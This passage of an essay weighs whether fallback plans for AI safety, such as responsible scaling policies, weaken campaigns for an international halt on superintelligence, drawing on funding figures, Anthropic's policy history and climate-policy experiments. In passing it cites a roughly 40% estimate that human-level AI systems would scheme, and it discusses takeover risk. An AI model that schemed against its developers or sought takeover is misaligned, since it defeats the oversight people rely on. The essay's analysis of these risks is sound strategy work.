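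A MIRI staff member who had worked on the essay replied that this assumed the hardest part was already done, since the company would need AI systems it could trust with difficult, open-ended research. He also expected better AI to speed up capabilities work more than safety work, so safety would fall further behind. Greenblatt accepted that companies might never get such trustworthy systems. He put the chance of scheming in systems of that ability at roughly 40% if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. He still thought it would be significant if people only had to align systems of about human ability and could leave the rest of the work to those systems.

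The two sides mainly disagree about whether developers can make the first highly capable AI systems trustworthy enough to do alignment research. Experiments on current models provide some evidence but cannot settle the question, because current models are not yet those systems. For now, both sides rely on arguments and personal estimates. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* attributes to Yudkowsky a takeover risk above 98% and argues that his reasoning does not support so high a figure. If that criticism is right, the second case is much weaker, because the fallback would start from a lower takeover risk and reduce it by more percentage points.

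Both sides expect companies to be careless. Shlegeris said that companies would probably be "wildly more reckless" than the patient testing he had described. This weakens his case as a forecast, although a small, careful team inside a company might still do some of that testing. Yudkowsky conceded that if a couple of extra years of testing were enough, the world might get them with less sacrifice than a global shutdown would require. In that case, a slowdown would be the natural demand.

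### How each effort reduces the value of the other

Fallback work and halt campaigns are partial substitutes even if they share no money, staff or political attention. A better fallback reduces the benefit of a halt, because people lose less if the halt fails. In the first case, each extra percentage point of halt probability lowers total risk by 0.38 points without the fallback and by 0.28 points with it. The fallback is also less likely to be needed when a halt is more likely. If the chance of a halt rose from 10% to 50%, the fallback would lower total risk by 5 points instead of 9.

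Doing both therefore cuts risk by a little less than the sum of their separate effects. In the first case, a campaign that raised the chance of a halt by ten points would cut total risk by 3.8 points on its own, and the fallback would cut it by 9. Together they would cut it by 11.8, one point less than the sum. In the second case the overlap is only a tenth of a point, because the fallback hardly changes how much risk a halt would remove.

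A donor who moves money from a halt campaign to fallback work may therefore be choosing sensibly if the fallback has improved. But both efforts reduce the risk, so when there are resources for both, it usually makes sense to pursue both unless one seriously damages the other. The MIRI staff member who argued with Greenblatt said he was glad that humanity had a broad portfolio of approaches. He wanted a moratorium to be a central part of it because he was deeply uncertain and thought a moratorium would solve the most problems in the most scenarios.

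### What the model leaves out

The model accounts for whether a halt happens but not when. A halt might come after several more years of development, perhaps because an accident frightened governments. A fallback that kept people safe until then would lower rH as well as r1, so the model underestimates its benefit. But a halt that late might not prevent disaster. MIRI thinks a wait-and-see policy is probably not survivable, since nobody can predict the point of no return. A fallback plan that encouraged governments to wait could do harm even if it didn't reduce the chance of an eventual halt.

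Governments might also agree to a slowdown, which the model omits. Suppose, in the second case, that every halt the fallback plan prevented became a slowdown with a 60% risk of catastrophe. Each percentage point lost from the chance of a halt would then add 0.4 points of risk instead of 0.77, and the break-even loss would nearly double, to 2.25 points. A halt could also collapse after it began, so rH has to include that risk, and people would need a fallback again if it happened.

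Shared causes of failure could weaken the optimistic argument the most. A government that ignores warnings and refuses a halt may also let companies skip safety tests, so the fallback may be carried out worst in the situations where it is most needed. If this carelessness meant that the fallback in the first case lowered the risk only from 45% to 43%, the break-even loss would drop from 32 points to 5. That is half the chance of a halt, so the plan could now do net harm, which was impossible before.

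## Do fallback plans take people and money from halt campaigns?

A fallback plan could make a halt less likely by taking people and money that a halt campaign would otherwise get. Far more of both go into making continued AI development safer than into trying to stop it. But that gap alone doesn't show that halt campaigns have lost anything, because many of the researchers and donors who support safety work might never have supported a halt campaign.

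### Staff and budgets

The most detailed count of staff, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that about 600 people work full-time in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2022 the same author counted 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. The new count includes 20 people at PauseAI, 10 at ControlAI, 10 at the Future of Life Institute and 5 at MIRI, together about 4% of the field. The technical safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have 90 people.

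These numbers are rough. Their author called them intuitive guesses, based on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people, not 30, and another suspected the whole count was too low by half or more. Five also looks low for MIRI, which spent about $7 million that year. But even if the four halt groups had three times as many staff as estimated, they would make up little more than a tenth of the field.

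Safety work is tiny compared with the effort to make AI more capable. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Very few of the 600 technical workers write fallback plans. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2040*, accounts for five of them, and Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligence, sought only $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). Most of the other workers do research that the plans depend on, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and some of that research would also help enforce a halt. The argument over resources is therefore mostly about safety research rather than writing plans.

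Most of the money for this research comes from a few funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports both safety research and efforts to restrict AI. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) tracks these and other funders, and MIRI (2025) published its spending and budget before a fundraiser.

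| Organisation | Amount | How the figure was made |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168M in 2024, $351M in 2025, over $1B expected in 2026 | Coefficient Giving's own total of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250M expected in 2026 | Manifund's estimate; the foundation has not listed its AI safety grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M in 2025, $64M in 2026 | the fund's own totals, reported by Manifund |
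| MIRI | $7.1M spent in 2025, $8M budget for 2026 | MIRI's own projections |
| Future of Life Institute | $7.1M in grants in 2025 | its grants page, which leaves out its own campaigns |

Manifund's estimates of what its 13 funders will give in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. That total is probably too high, since some funders give through others and a few of the figures are only targets. Halt groups spend far less. PauseAI's international organisation has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and Miller, of PauseAI UK, put that branch's costs at about £100,000 a year.

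Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, where Greenblatt and Shlegeris work. The two-year total is over four times MIRI's annual budget, although it supports the whole laboratory and not just Greenblatt and Shlegeris's planning.

### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described two opposing camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* He wrote that people in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They think someone will build it anyway because of commercial competition, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first. People in Camp B oppose the race because they expect it to end in loss of control or extinction.

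Tegmark thinks the camps also differ on regulation, with Camp A tending to prefer voluntary commitments and Camp B wanting binding standards like those for new medicines. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but when Tegmark invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, none did.

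Some readers agreed with the distinction but feared that asking people to pick a side would harden it. One proposed three groups instead: people who do safety research because they think stopping the race is nearly impossible, people who try to stop the race because they think building superintelligence safely during it is nearly impossible, and people who are unsure and want both efforts to have enough resources. Another reader replied that hardly anyone who claimed to be unsure acted that way. Greenblatt doesn't fit well into either of Tegmark's camps, since he would prefer a slowdown but mostly works on what to do without one.

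### "Plan 1 and Plan 2"

A reply from the same month, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, classifies the work rather than the people doing it. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and put humanity on a better course, so that people can build an aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the transition to superintelligence go well even if the race continues.

The author is pessimistic about alignment but does not think the plans conflict. People working on Plan 1 can be glad that others are preparing for its failure, and people working on Plan 2 can agree that Plan 1 would be safer if it were possible. The author complains that many people working on Plan 2 won't say so publicly, for example by signing the Statement on Superintelligence.

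The post's main claim is that Plan 2 gets so much more money that an extra contribution to Plan 1 does more good, even for people who place more hope in Plan 2. It gives no figures, but the budgets above support the first half of the claim. (General AI policy doesn't count as Plan 1, because the author thinks much of it would do nothing about extinction.)

The second half depends on diminishing returns. Suppose every doubling of a field's budget brings the same benefit, and that safety research gets $1 billion a year and halt campaigns get $50 million. In percentage terms, an extra dollar then increases the halt budget 20 times as much as it would the research budget. A donor who thought that doubling the research budget would do ten times as much good as doubling the halt budget should still give the next dollar to a halt campaign, where it would do twice as much good.

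That reasoning fails if campaigns achieve nothing until they are very large, or if they do harm. ControlAI makes its own case for more money in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence). One reader warned that awareness of AI risk had already led people to found OpenAI and Anthropic, and feared that the same warnings might lead governments to start an arms race.

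In the comments on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, one reader argued that how neglected a plan is should matter more than how much people believe in it, so even a pessimist should do safety research if nobody else is. Another thought the plans were somewhat opposed, because outsiders who see many experts working only on Plan 2 may think the danger is manageable.

### Why might sincere researchers stay silent?

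The post also gives a social explanation for researchers' reluctance to support a halt. Its author believes that some people want status and have persuaded themselves that they must reach superintelligence first because they would be the most careful. Researchers who sincerely want to reduce the risk often belong to the same communities and absorb some of these attitudes. The author sees a spectrum between the two groups and worries that Tegmark's question would push sincere researchers further towards those who want to race.

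Some anecdotes support this. Tegmark reports that an employee of a leading AI company would have signed the 2025 statement but feared for his career. ControlAI's staff say that many company researchers worry about extinction but don't talk about it publicly.

Others stay silent because they disagree. An OpenAI employee would not sign, telling Tegmark's readers that the statement was too vague to become good law and that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. The employee did not expect signatories to suffer for signing, and knew of nobody at OpenAI who had faced pushback for supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

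In the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a participant campaigning for international coordination listed further reasons that researchers might sincerely hold: a long pause might become unstable, governments might not agree to one before they see frightening demonstrations, and the bureaucracy needed to enforce it might stifle other innovation. The same participant thought some researchers also wanted to feel important or in control. Another participant would not accept claims of sincerity from experts who refused to defend their views against strong technical criticism.

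Nobody in these discussions measured how much of the silence comes from social pressure. If pressure from AI companies is the main cause, abandoning fallback plans would not remove that pressure, because the companies would still employ many of the researchers.

### Imbalance and diversion

Safety research could be much larger than halt campaigning without having taken anything from it. Suppose a company hires 20 safety researchers who would otherwise have worked on making its models more capable. The imbalance grows, but no halt campaign has lost anyone. But if a donor gives safety research $1 million that would otherwise have gone to PauseAI, that does take money from halt campaigning.

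Much of the money for safety research would probably never have gone to halt campaigns. AI companies pay their own safety teams and are unlikely to finance a campaign against their main business. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, would probably not finance one either. Schmidt Sciences, another funder that Manifund lists, concentrates on academic research and also pays for work to speed up AI.

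Some funders have set limits on advocacy or found it hard to support. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund won't recommend grants for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse", according to Manifund. A halt campaign can comply with that rule, and Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, but a protest movement has more reason to worry about the rule than a laboratory does. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, its managers partly blamed institutional friction over several kinds of grants, including policy-related ones. If funders avoid advocacy for such reasons, cutting their spending on fallback work would not give halt campaigns more money.

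Direct competition is more likely where the same people judge both kinds of proposal. In *AMA*, Elmore (2024) reported that PauseAI US, which she founded, had received nothing in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and had only enough money to last until the end of the year. In such a round, a grant to a laboratory can leave less for a protest group. But the total funding can also grow. In 2026 Tallinn and Moskovitz put $63 million into the main round, more than twice the upper end of the fund's predicted range.

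Moskovitz is the most important test, since he could clearly pay for either. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from him, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, and $3.4 million from the fundraiser itself. He gave this while Coefficient Giving was rapidly expanding its safety grants, so more money for research did not prevent more money for a halt. He might have given MIRI more if he had thought less of safety research, but Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, which might have received the money instead.

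Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits its work more than anything else. Time its staff spend on research grants is time away from assessing halt campaigns, so fallback work might take attention from a halt even when there is enough money for both.

Even a small diversion of money could matter because halt campaigns have small budgets. One per cent of Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 would be $10 million, more than MIRI's yearly budget. ControlAI's staff estimate that $50 million a year would give them about a 10% chance of achieving a ban, and $500 million about 30%. If the chance rose in proportion to funding up to $50 million, losing $10 million a year would lower it by two percentage points. That would be enough for a fallback to do net harm in the break-even model's pessimistic example, but not in its optimistic one. Readers doubted the estimate, and if it is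 ten times too high, the loss would be too small for a fallback to do net harm in either example.

### Could safety researchers become campaigners?

The clearest career moves are from research to halt campaigning. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* reports that its author was leaving alignment research after about three and a half years to work on Plan 1, because too little time remained. MIRI made the same change as an organisation. The participant who was campaigning for coordination expected to return to research after doing "all the obvious things for waking up the world".

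These cases do not show fallback work drawing campaigners away, but they cannot rule it out, because they cover only career moves and so miss anyone who took a research job without ever considering campaigning.

The two kinds of work mostly need different skills, and outreach to lawmakers doesn't require training in machine learning. ControlAI says the people who began its work with lawmakers had no insider networks and at most a few years of policy experience. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), about three full-time advisers in Britain won 125 signatures in sixteen months for a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI. In the United States, one staff member, joined near the end by a second, briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months.

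Lack of money seems to hold halt groups back at least as much as lack of recruits. In December 2025, MIRI did not know whether it would hire just one or two more communications staff or many more, partly because it was unsure of its funding.

A researcher might therefore say that people should do what they are best at. Halt advocates can answer that this ignores how few people work on a halt. Technical safety has about 600 people and the four halt groups have about 45, so one new worker increases the halt staff by a percentage about 13 times larger than they would increase the technical safety staff. If doubling either group were equally valuable, a researcher would do more good by staying in research only if they were more than 13 times as good at it as at campaigning.

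Some specialists may well be that much better at research, particularly if they are poor at talking to politicians. The argument from skill is weaker for donors, because a halt group can use their money to hire people with the right skills. Researchers can also help a halt campaign without changing jobs. An expert who agrees with a ban can sign a statement in a few minutes, and ControlAI's staff blame the lack of progress towards an international agreement on experts who have not been open about their fears. In the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, one participant suggested that people could keep trying to solve alignment while giving money to those trying to stop the race.

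## Do fallback plans weaken political pressure for a halt?

Fallback work could change what politicians think about a halt even if it took no money or staff from halt campaigns. An official who reads a fallback plan might conclude that companies can safely continue developing AI. The official might also prefer the plan because it costs less than a halt, or delay a decision because experts seem to disagree.

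Most of the evidence concerns *responsible scaling policies* (RSPs), which AI companies began adopting in 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, helped develop the idea. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes an RSP as a company's statement of how capable a model it can handle with its present safeguards, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or scaling them up (mostly by training with more computing power) until those safeguards improve. An RSP is therefore a conditional pause, and also a fallback, because a company can adopt one without a halt.

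Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, told campaigners that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were the practical way to get a pause. He had spent three years at MIRI before working at Anthropic, where he helped draft the company's RSP. Critics feared that governments would accept RSPs instead of a pause.

### Do fallback plans make AI development look safe?

*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, also from 2023, objects to the name "responsible scaling" because it implies that companies know how to scale responsibly and that holding off for a long time is not an option. The post suggests that "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name if a company cannot rule out a 1% chance of extinction.

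The post compares RSPs with safety rules for nuclear power. American regulators require reactor designs to have an expected rate of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that rate because they understand how reactors fail. In most dangerous industries, a company first sets an acceptable level of risk and then has to show that its project stays below it. The RSPs of 2023 set no such level. They listed dangerous abilities to test for but didn't estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if the tests found nothing. An official could easily mistake a clean test result for proof of safety.

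In the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, one reader worried about inadequate policies that governments would find plausible, and thought these would be much worse than obviously inadequate ones. Hubinger said he shared this worry, but he thought good policy work and campaigning could still get strong RSPs from companies and governments.

Plan authors can reduce the danger by saying plainly what their plans cannot do. METR did so when it wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. The critical post argued that every RSP should open with such a warning and link to policies that would be sufficient. Some tiered plans are blunter, and Greenblatt's 75% estimate for Plan E will not reassure anyone who reads it. But a minister may see only a summary, and a company that needs customers and investors has reasons to make that summary more comforting.

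### A cheaper measure to support

Whether a milder measure takes votes from a halt depends on how the measure's supporters would vote if it weren't an option. In a legislature of 100 members, for example, 30 might want a halt, 45 might want no new restrictions, and 25 might most want a law requiring safety tests.

Suppose the 25 would accept a halt if the only alternative were doing nothing. In a vote between those two options, the halt wins by 55 to 45. If somebody then proposes the testing law, the 25 switch to it, and so do the 45, who dislike it less than a halt. The testing law beats the halt by 70 to 30, so the halt has lost its majority because the testing law was proposed.

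Now suppose the 25 would rather do nothing than have a halt. The halt loses 70 to 30 whether or not anyone proposes the testing law. The testing law passes 55 to 45 against doing nothing, so proposing it gets the country safety tests without hurting the halt campaign.

The second case looks closer to current politics, since governments lack the political will for a halt, as Scher and colleagues concede. But an accident could change the minds of the 25. A halt would then have its best chance in years, and that is when a testing law that was ready to adopt would harm it most.

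Plan authors can fairly answer that AI companies would propose mild rules after an accident whether or not safety researchers had written a fallback plan. Halt advocates choosing between a rule from company lobbyists and one from safety researchers should prefer the researchers' rule, unless its better reputation wins over people who would have rejected the lobbyists' rule.

### Experts who look divided

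In October 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his company's RSP on a podcast that one of Hubinger's critics quoted. He placed it between two extremes, held by people who wanted to build and release AI as fast as possible and people who wanted to stop for a fixed period or indefinitely. He said the second position "doesn't make much sense to me either". Listeners therefore heard the head of a company known for its concern about safety reject a halt while presenting a fallback plan.

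Other RSP supporters took care not to do this. Hubinger said he was happy that campaigners were making strong demands. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) argued that governments that shared its view of the risk would already have policies that often led to temporary pauses or slowdowns. They might require better security before a company trained a larger model, or limit how fast training compute could grow.

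One participant in the discussion of Hubinger's post ranked an internationally coordinated stop first and good RSPs second, well ahead of a pause by a single company. The stop would cover chip production as well as training and last perhaps 20 years to begin with. The participant suggested that supporters of RSPs who agreed should perhaps say so publicly.

Without such a statement, people have to guess whether someone favours a pause. Karnofsky spent several months of 2023 trying to get companies to adopt RSPs. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if companies built advanced AI soon with something like current methods, yet he wrote in *We're Not Ready* that a number of people had asked him whether he favoured a pause.

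Suppressing fallback plans would not make experts agree, however. Some safety researchers opposed a pause in 2023 for reasons unrelated to RSPs, and officials would have heard their objections even without RSPs. These researchers feared that a pause would leave alignment researchers with only weak models to study and push development into countries with looser rules. They also expected chips to keep improving during a pause, by a factor of about 16 over ten years, so that AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended.

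### Should campaigners ask for a treaty?

Halt advocates also have to choose between demanding what they think is necessary and what they think governments might accept. In 2025, for example, people in and around MIRI argued over whether to use the word "treaty".

Some people had heard that American national security experts disliked the word "treaty". In American law, a treaty is an international agreement that needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so the experts might assume that a campaigner who used the word loosely did not know what it meant. Congress can also approve an international agreement by simple majorities in both houses, although in practice that takes 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A president can make some agreements alone, but AI companies would probably challenge in court a ban that rested only on the president's authority.

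MIRI asked people with more political experience whether to call for an "agreement" or a "treaty". They advised that "agreement" would attract support more easily, but that "treaty" was closer to what MIRI wanted, because governments find treaties harder to abandon. MIRI chose "treaty" for the online material that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because it wanted to say what would reliably keep people alive, so that politicians could at least discuss it. MIRI reasoned that if it asked for something weaker and got it, the result might still be a catastrophe, and that other people could work on the best available compromise.

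MIRI's staff did not all agree. One said they would not want every group to campaign as the book does, but was glad that MIRI was willing to. The November 2025 draft is called an "agreement".

Fallback plans do less damage if the groups demanding a halt leave them to others, because a campaign that publishes its compromise beside its main demand shows negotiators what it would settle for. MIRI has taken that risk with its off switch proposal, though an off switch would at least prepare for a halt.

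### The 2023 case against public pressure

Some safety researchers argued in 2023 that campaigning for a pause would do harm even if it roused the public. They expected AI companies to respond with safety work that looked good to outsiders, and at worst to replace their safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff. Alignment research seemed especially vulnerable because it is technical and hard to explain. Governments might make the same mistake, as they arguably did when they responded to environmental campaigns by banning plastic straws. A bitter public argument could also stop legislators from passing measures they would otherwise have passed quietly.

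These researchers granted that public pressure gets more done, which they called a huge advantage, but they doubted that it would get the right things done. A mass campaign can only get across a message of perhaps five words, so it would end up demanding an unconditional pause, and they thought a conditional one was better.

Under their proposal, regulators would require tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. A developer whose model did well enough on these tests would have to stop until it could show the risk was under control. The pause would come later than campaigners wanted, when researchers had stronger models to study. It might also last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop. Almost anyone could support a rule against building very dangerous AI systems,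 and companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing.

They recognised that an unconditional pause is simpler to explain, harder to cheat, and less likely to come too late. They even thought the best outcome might be a permanent worldwide ban, with one closely monitored government project to build safe AI. They set this option aside because they believed almost everyone considered it unrealistic.

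Supporters of an early pause replied that governments would act too slowly. A new law can take months or years to come into force. Talks on nuclear arms treaties between just two countries have lasted three or four years, after years of effort to start them. If governments began only when a model failed its tests, companies might build much more dangerous ones before any agreement took effect.

### How RSPs were meant to lead to a pause

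Hubinger described how voluntary RSPs could become binding limits. Companies would promise to stop scaling when their models reached certain abilities. At first they would need only *capability evaluations*, which test what a model could do if it tried, because a model that can't take over the world is safe in that respect whatever its goals are. Once governments saw the promises working, they would turn them into law.

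Stronger models would also need *safety evaluations*, which test what a model would try to do. Nobody knew how to make these reliable, so Hubinger wanted companies to leave an explicit gap in their RSPs for researchers to fill. If researchers could not yet understand models' inner workings by the time models were capable of a takeover, companies would have to stop scaling and put their resources into that research.

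He thought RSPs would win support because they asked companies to give up possible future gains, which people do more readily than they give up present ones. He also thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies had accepted a safety standard and the rest had not. He considered calls for a pause too vague to act on because campaigners did not say when it should end, and he urged them to write their conditions for resuming into RSPs instead. He thought even people who wanted a permanent stop would do best to campaign for RSPs with conditions that were practically impossible to meet.

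Several readers rejected the charge of vagueness. The Future of Life Institute's letter was fairly specific about length and scope. One reader said development should resume when scientists understood much better how to build advanced AI without a large risk of extinction. Nobody could yet turn that condition into a test, which the reader saw as a reason to pause.

Manheim later answered a similar complaint about treaties in *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* (2026). He argued that countries with clear and largely shared goals end up with strong treaties, so campaigners don't need to settle the technical terms in advance. If he is right, RSPs had less of an advantage over a halt than Hubinger supposed.

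Another objection was that an RSP lets development continue until a test reveals danger, whereas the pause that the Future of Life Institute wanted would have stopped development until somebody showed that it was safe to continue. If testers overlooked a danger, development would continue under an RSP but not under the pause.

As METR originally described them, RSPs also allowed a company to keep scaling if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* called this exception a "white knight clause" that destroyed the commitment.

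### What happened to Anthropic's promise

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. It also wrote then that other companies building dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to build them too. In the second version of the policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold first, or was about to.

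On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests had not produced the clear warnings it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk of helping someone make a weapon, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. It also said that governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and economic growth, and that some safeguards later models would need looked impossible for one company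 to provide. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. The policy's commitments related to competitors are in an appendix.

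The ambiguous test results weaken the 2023 case for a conditional pause, which relied on evidence of danger becoming clearer as models improved. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the policy's revision, described the problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic had introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected this uncertainty to last a long time. If Anthropic paused while the evidence was unclear, he thought, people would see it as crying wolf, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

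Karnofsky also wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs. He had hoped they would push companies to improve their safeguards, give lawmakers measures to copy and build agreement about the risks. Readers objected that Anthropic's staff had told them something else. One reported hearing from employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

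Yudkowsky, whom *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the faintest confidence in the policy. He asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. (A reader who wanted to give him the credit asked where he had said so beforehand.)

Hubinger saw it as a strength that the strictest conditions in Anthropic's promise would apply only to future models. That made the promise easy to make, but nobody could tell whether Anthropic would keep it until keeping it became hard. A halt advocate who in 2023 had dropped the demand for a pause in return for that promise would have had neither the pause nor the promise by spring 2026.

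### Did RSPs reduce support for a halt?

RSPs cannot explain why companies ignored the first call for a pause. The six months that the Future of Life Institute had asked for were nearly over when Anthropic announced its RSP.

The plans could have done more damage in the months that followed. Karnofsky recalls that they appeared when the chances of strict regulation seemed close to their highest. Hinton, Bengio and others had recently begun to warn the public, Britain was about to hold an AI safety summit, and a US executive order was on the way. Governments might have been most open to a compulsory pause then, just as companies were offering to manage the risk themselves.

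Anthropic says the principles behind RSPs helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI, which require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Hubinger had hoped for roughly this progression from company policy to law, but governments have gone only part of the way. Karnofsky does not think they have come close to requiring a pause under any circumstances. He found policymakers much more willing to require things that AI companies already did, but no company was pausing.

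A halt advocate could reasonably conclude that RSPs set an upper limit on regulation, because lawmakers looking for a model found documents that companies were already producing and made those compulsory. A defender of RSPs could just as reasonably conclude that these laws were the most anyone could have passed, and that without RSPs there would have been less regulation and still no pause. The turn towards competitiveness, which Anthropic blames for slow progress, would have hurt a halt campaign with or without RSPs.

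We can't tell from the record which of them is right, because nobody knows what governments would have done without the policies. Good evidence would include testimony from officials who were seriously considering a pause in 2023 but chose RSPs instead. The critics of 2023 could not offer any such evidence, because they were predicting an effect that had not had time to happen. Comparing countries would not help much, because the same few companies sell the same models in most of them.

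Demands for a halt grew after companies adopted RSPs. The Statement on Superintelligence, MIRI's draft agreement, and the British and American bills all came later. RSPs evidently did not prevent a halt campaign from forming, but it might have formed sooner or grown larger without them.

At the start of 2025, one reader returned to Hubinger's post and judged that voluntary RSPs were not "pauses done right", though RSPs enforced by governments, perhaps internationally, might be. The reader thought it unlikely that 80% of companies could be brought to adopt reasonable policies in time. Hubinger replied that government action had always been one of the steps he described. The reader accepted this but still thought the title was overstated. Many more people will have seen the title than read the steps.

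Abandoning the promise might even help halt campaigns. Karnofsky considered two ways regulators could interpret version 3.0. They might decide that companies do not mean what they say about safety and that nobody should base laws on it, or they might realise that companies cannot keep the risk low without regulation. He thought both conclusions were largely true, and halt advocates can use either.

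### The call for pacing in 2026

Seven months after Anthropic gave up its promise to stop even if other companies did not, its head joined the heads of OpenAI and xAI in calling for "pacing" AI development. The two moves can be reconciled. Karnofsky had objected to one company slowing down while others did not, and had also argued that the leader in a race can most credibly propose ending it without a winner. A leading company that asks everyone to slow down cannot easily be accused of doing so because it is losing.

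Miotti's reply that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction follows the same reasoning as the imaginary legislature example. Pacing gives members who fear AI an alternative to voting for a ban, and the companies they would otherwise have to fight approve of it. In Britain, members did have a ban to vote for, because Sobel introduced his bill in the same month.

The call also undermines an argument that companies had used against a halt. In 2023 Amodei could describe stopping as an extreme position and present his own company's policy as the sensible middle. By asking for a slower pace across the industry, he has accepted that companies should not each decide how fast to go, and he now disagrees with halt advocates about how strict the common limit should be. What halt advocates gain depends on who enforces that limit. A government would need inspectors and legal powers,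 which it could later use for a halt. If companies enforced the limit themselves, they could abandon it as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, and in the meantime ministers could cite it as a reason not to legislate.

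## What do climate policy and protest movements show about fallbacks and main demands?

Nobody can test whether governments would have chosen a pause in 2023 if responsible scaling policies had not existed. Climate researchers have a similar worry about their own fallbacks, and they have tested it on large groups of people. The main demand in climate policy is *mitigation*, or cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The fallbacks include removing carbon dioxide from the air and *solar geoengineering*, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere.

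Many people fear that the prospect of such fallbacks will weaken the will to cut emissions. Researchers call this *moral hazard*, a term from insurance, where it means that insured people take more risks. The effect appears only in some settings. *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application* cites an estimate that road deaths rise by 2% for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers, but reports no evidence that seat-belt laws make people drive more dangerously. One likely reason for the difference is that insurance spares a careless driver the cost of a lawsuit and a seat belt does not.

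### A mild measure beside a carbon tax

The experiments closest to the dispute over AI compare a strict climate measure with a mild one. Behavioural researchers in the United States published six of them in 2019. The strict measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild one was a rule that electricity companies must sign customers up with green suppliers unless they opt out. (Such defaults are a kind of "nudge", a policy that steers people without forbidding anything.)

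In the first experiment, 201 online participants read about both measures and then imagined themselves as policymakers. Half could either pass the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them passed it. The others could pass the tax, the green default, both or neither. Only 55% of them passed the tax, even though, unlike the members of the imaginary legislature, they did not have to choose between the two measures.

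The later experiments varied the wording, the question order and the kind of respondent. Two added a second pair of policies, with a larger social security tax as the strict measure and automatic enrolment in a retirement savings plan as the mild one.

| Participants and strict measure | Support without the mild option, or before it came up | Support with it, or after it came up |
|---|---|---|
| 201 online, carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
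| 401 online, carbon tax | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online, carbon tax with its costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online, carbon tax with its costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| 409 online, carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| 401 online, social security tax | 59% | 41% |
| 321 policy graduates, carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
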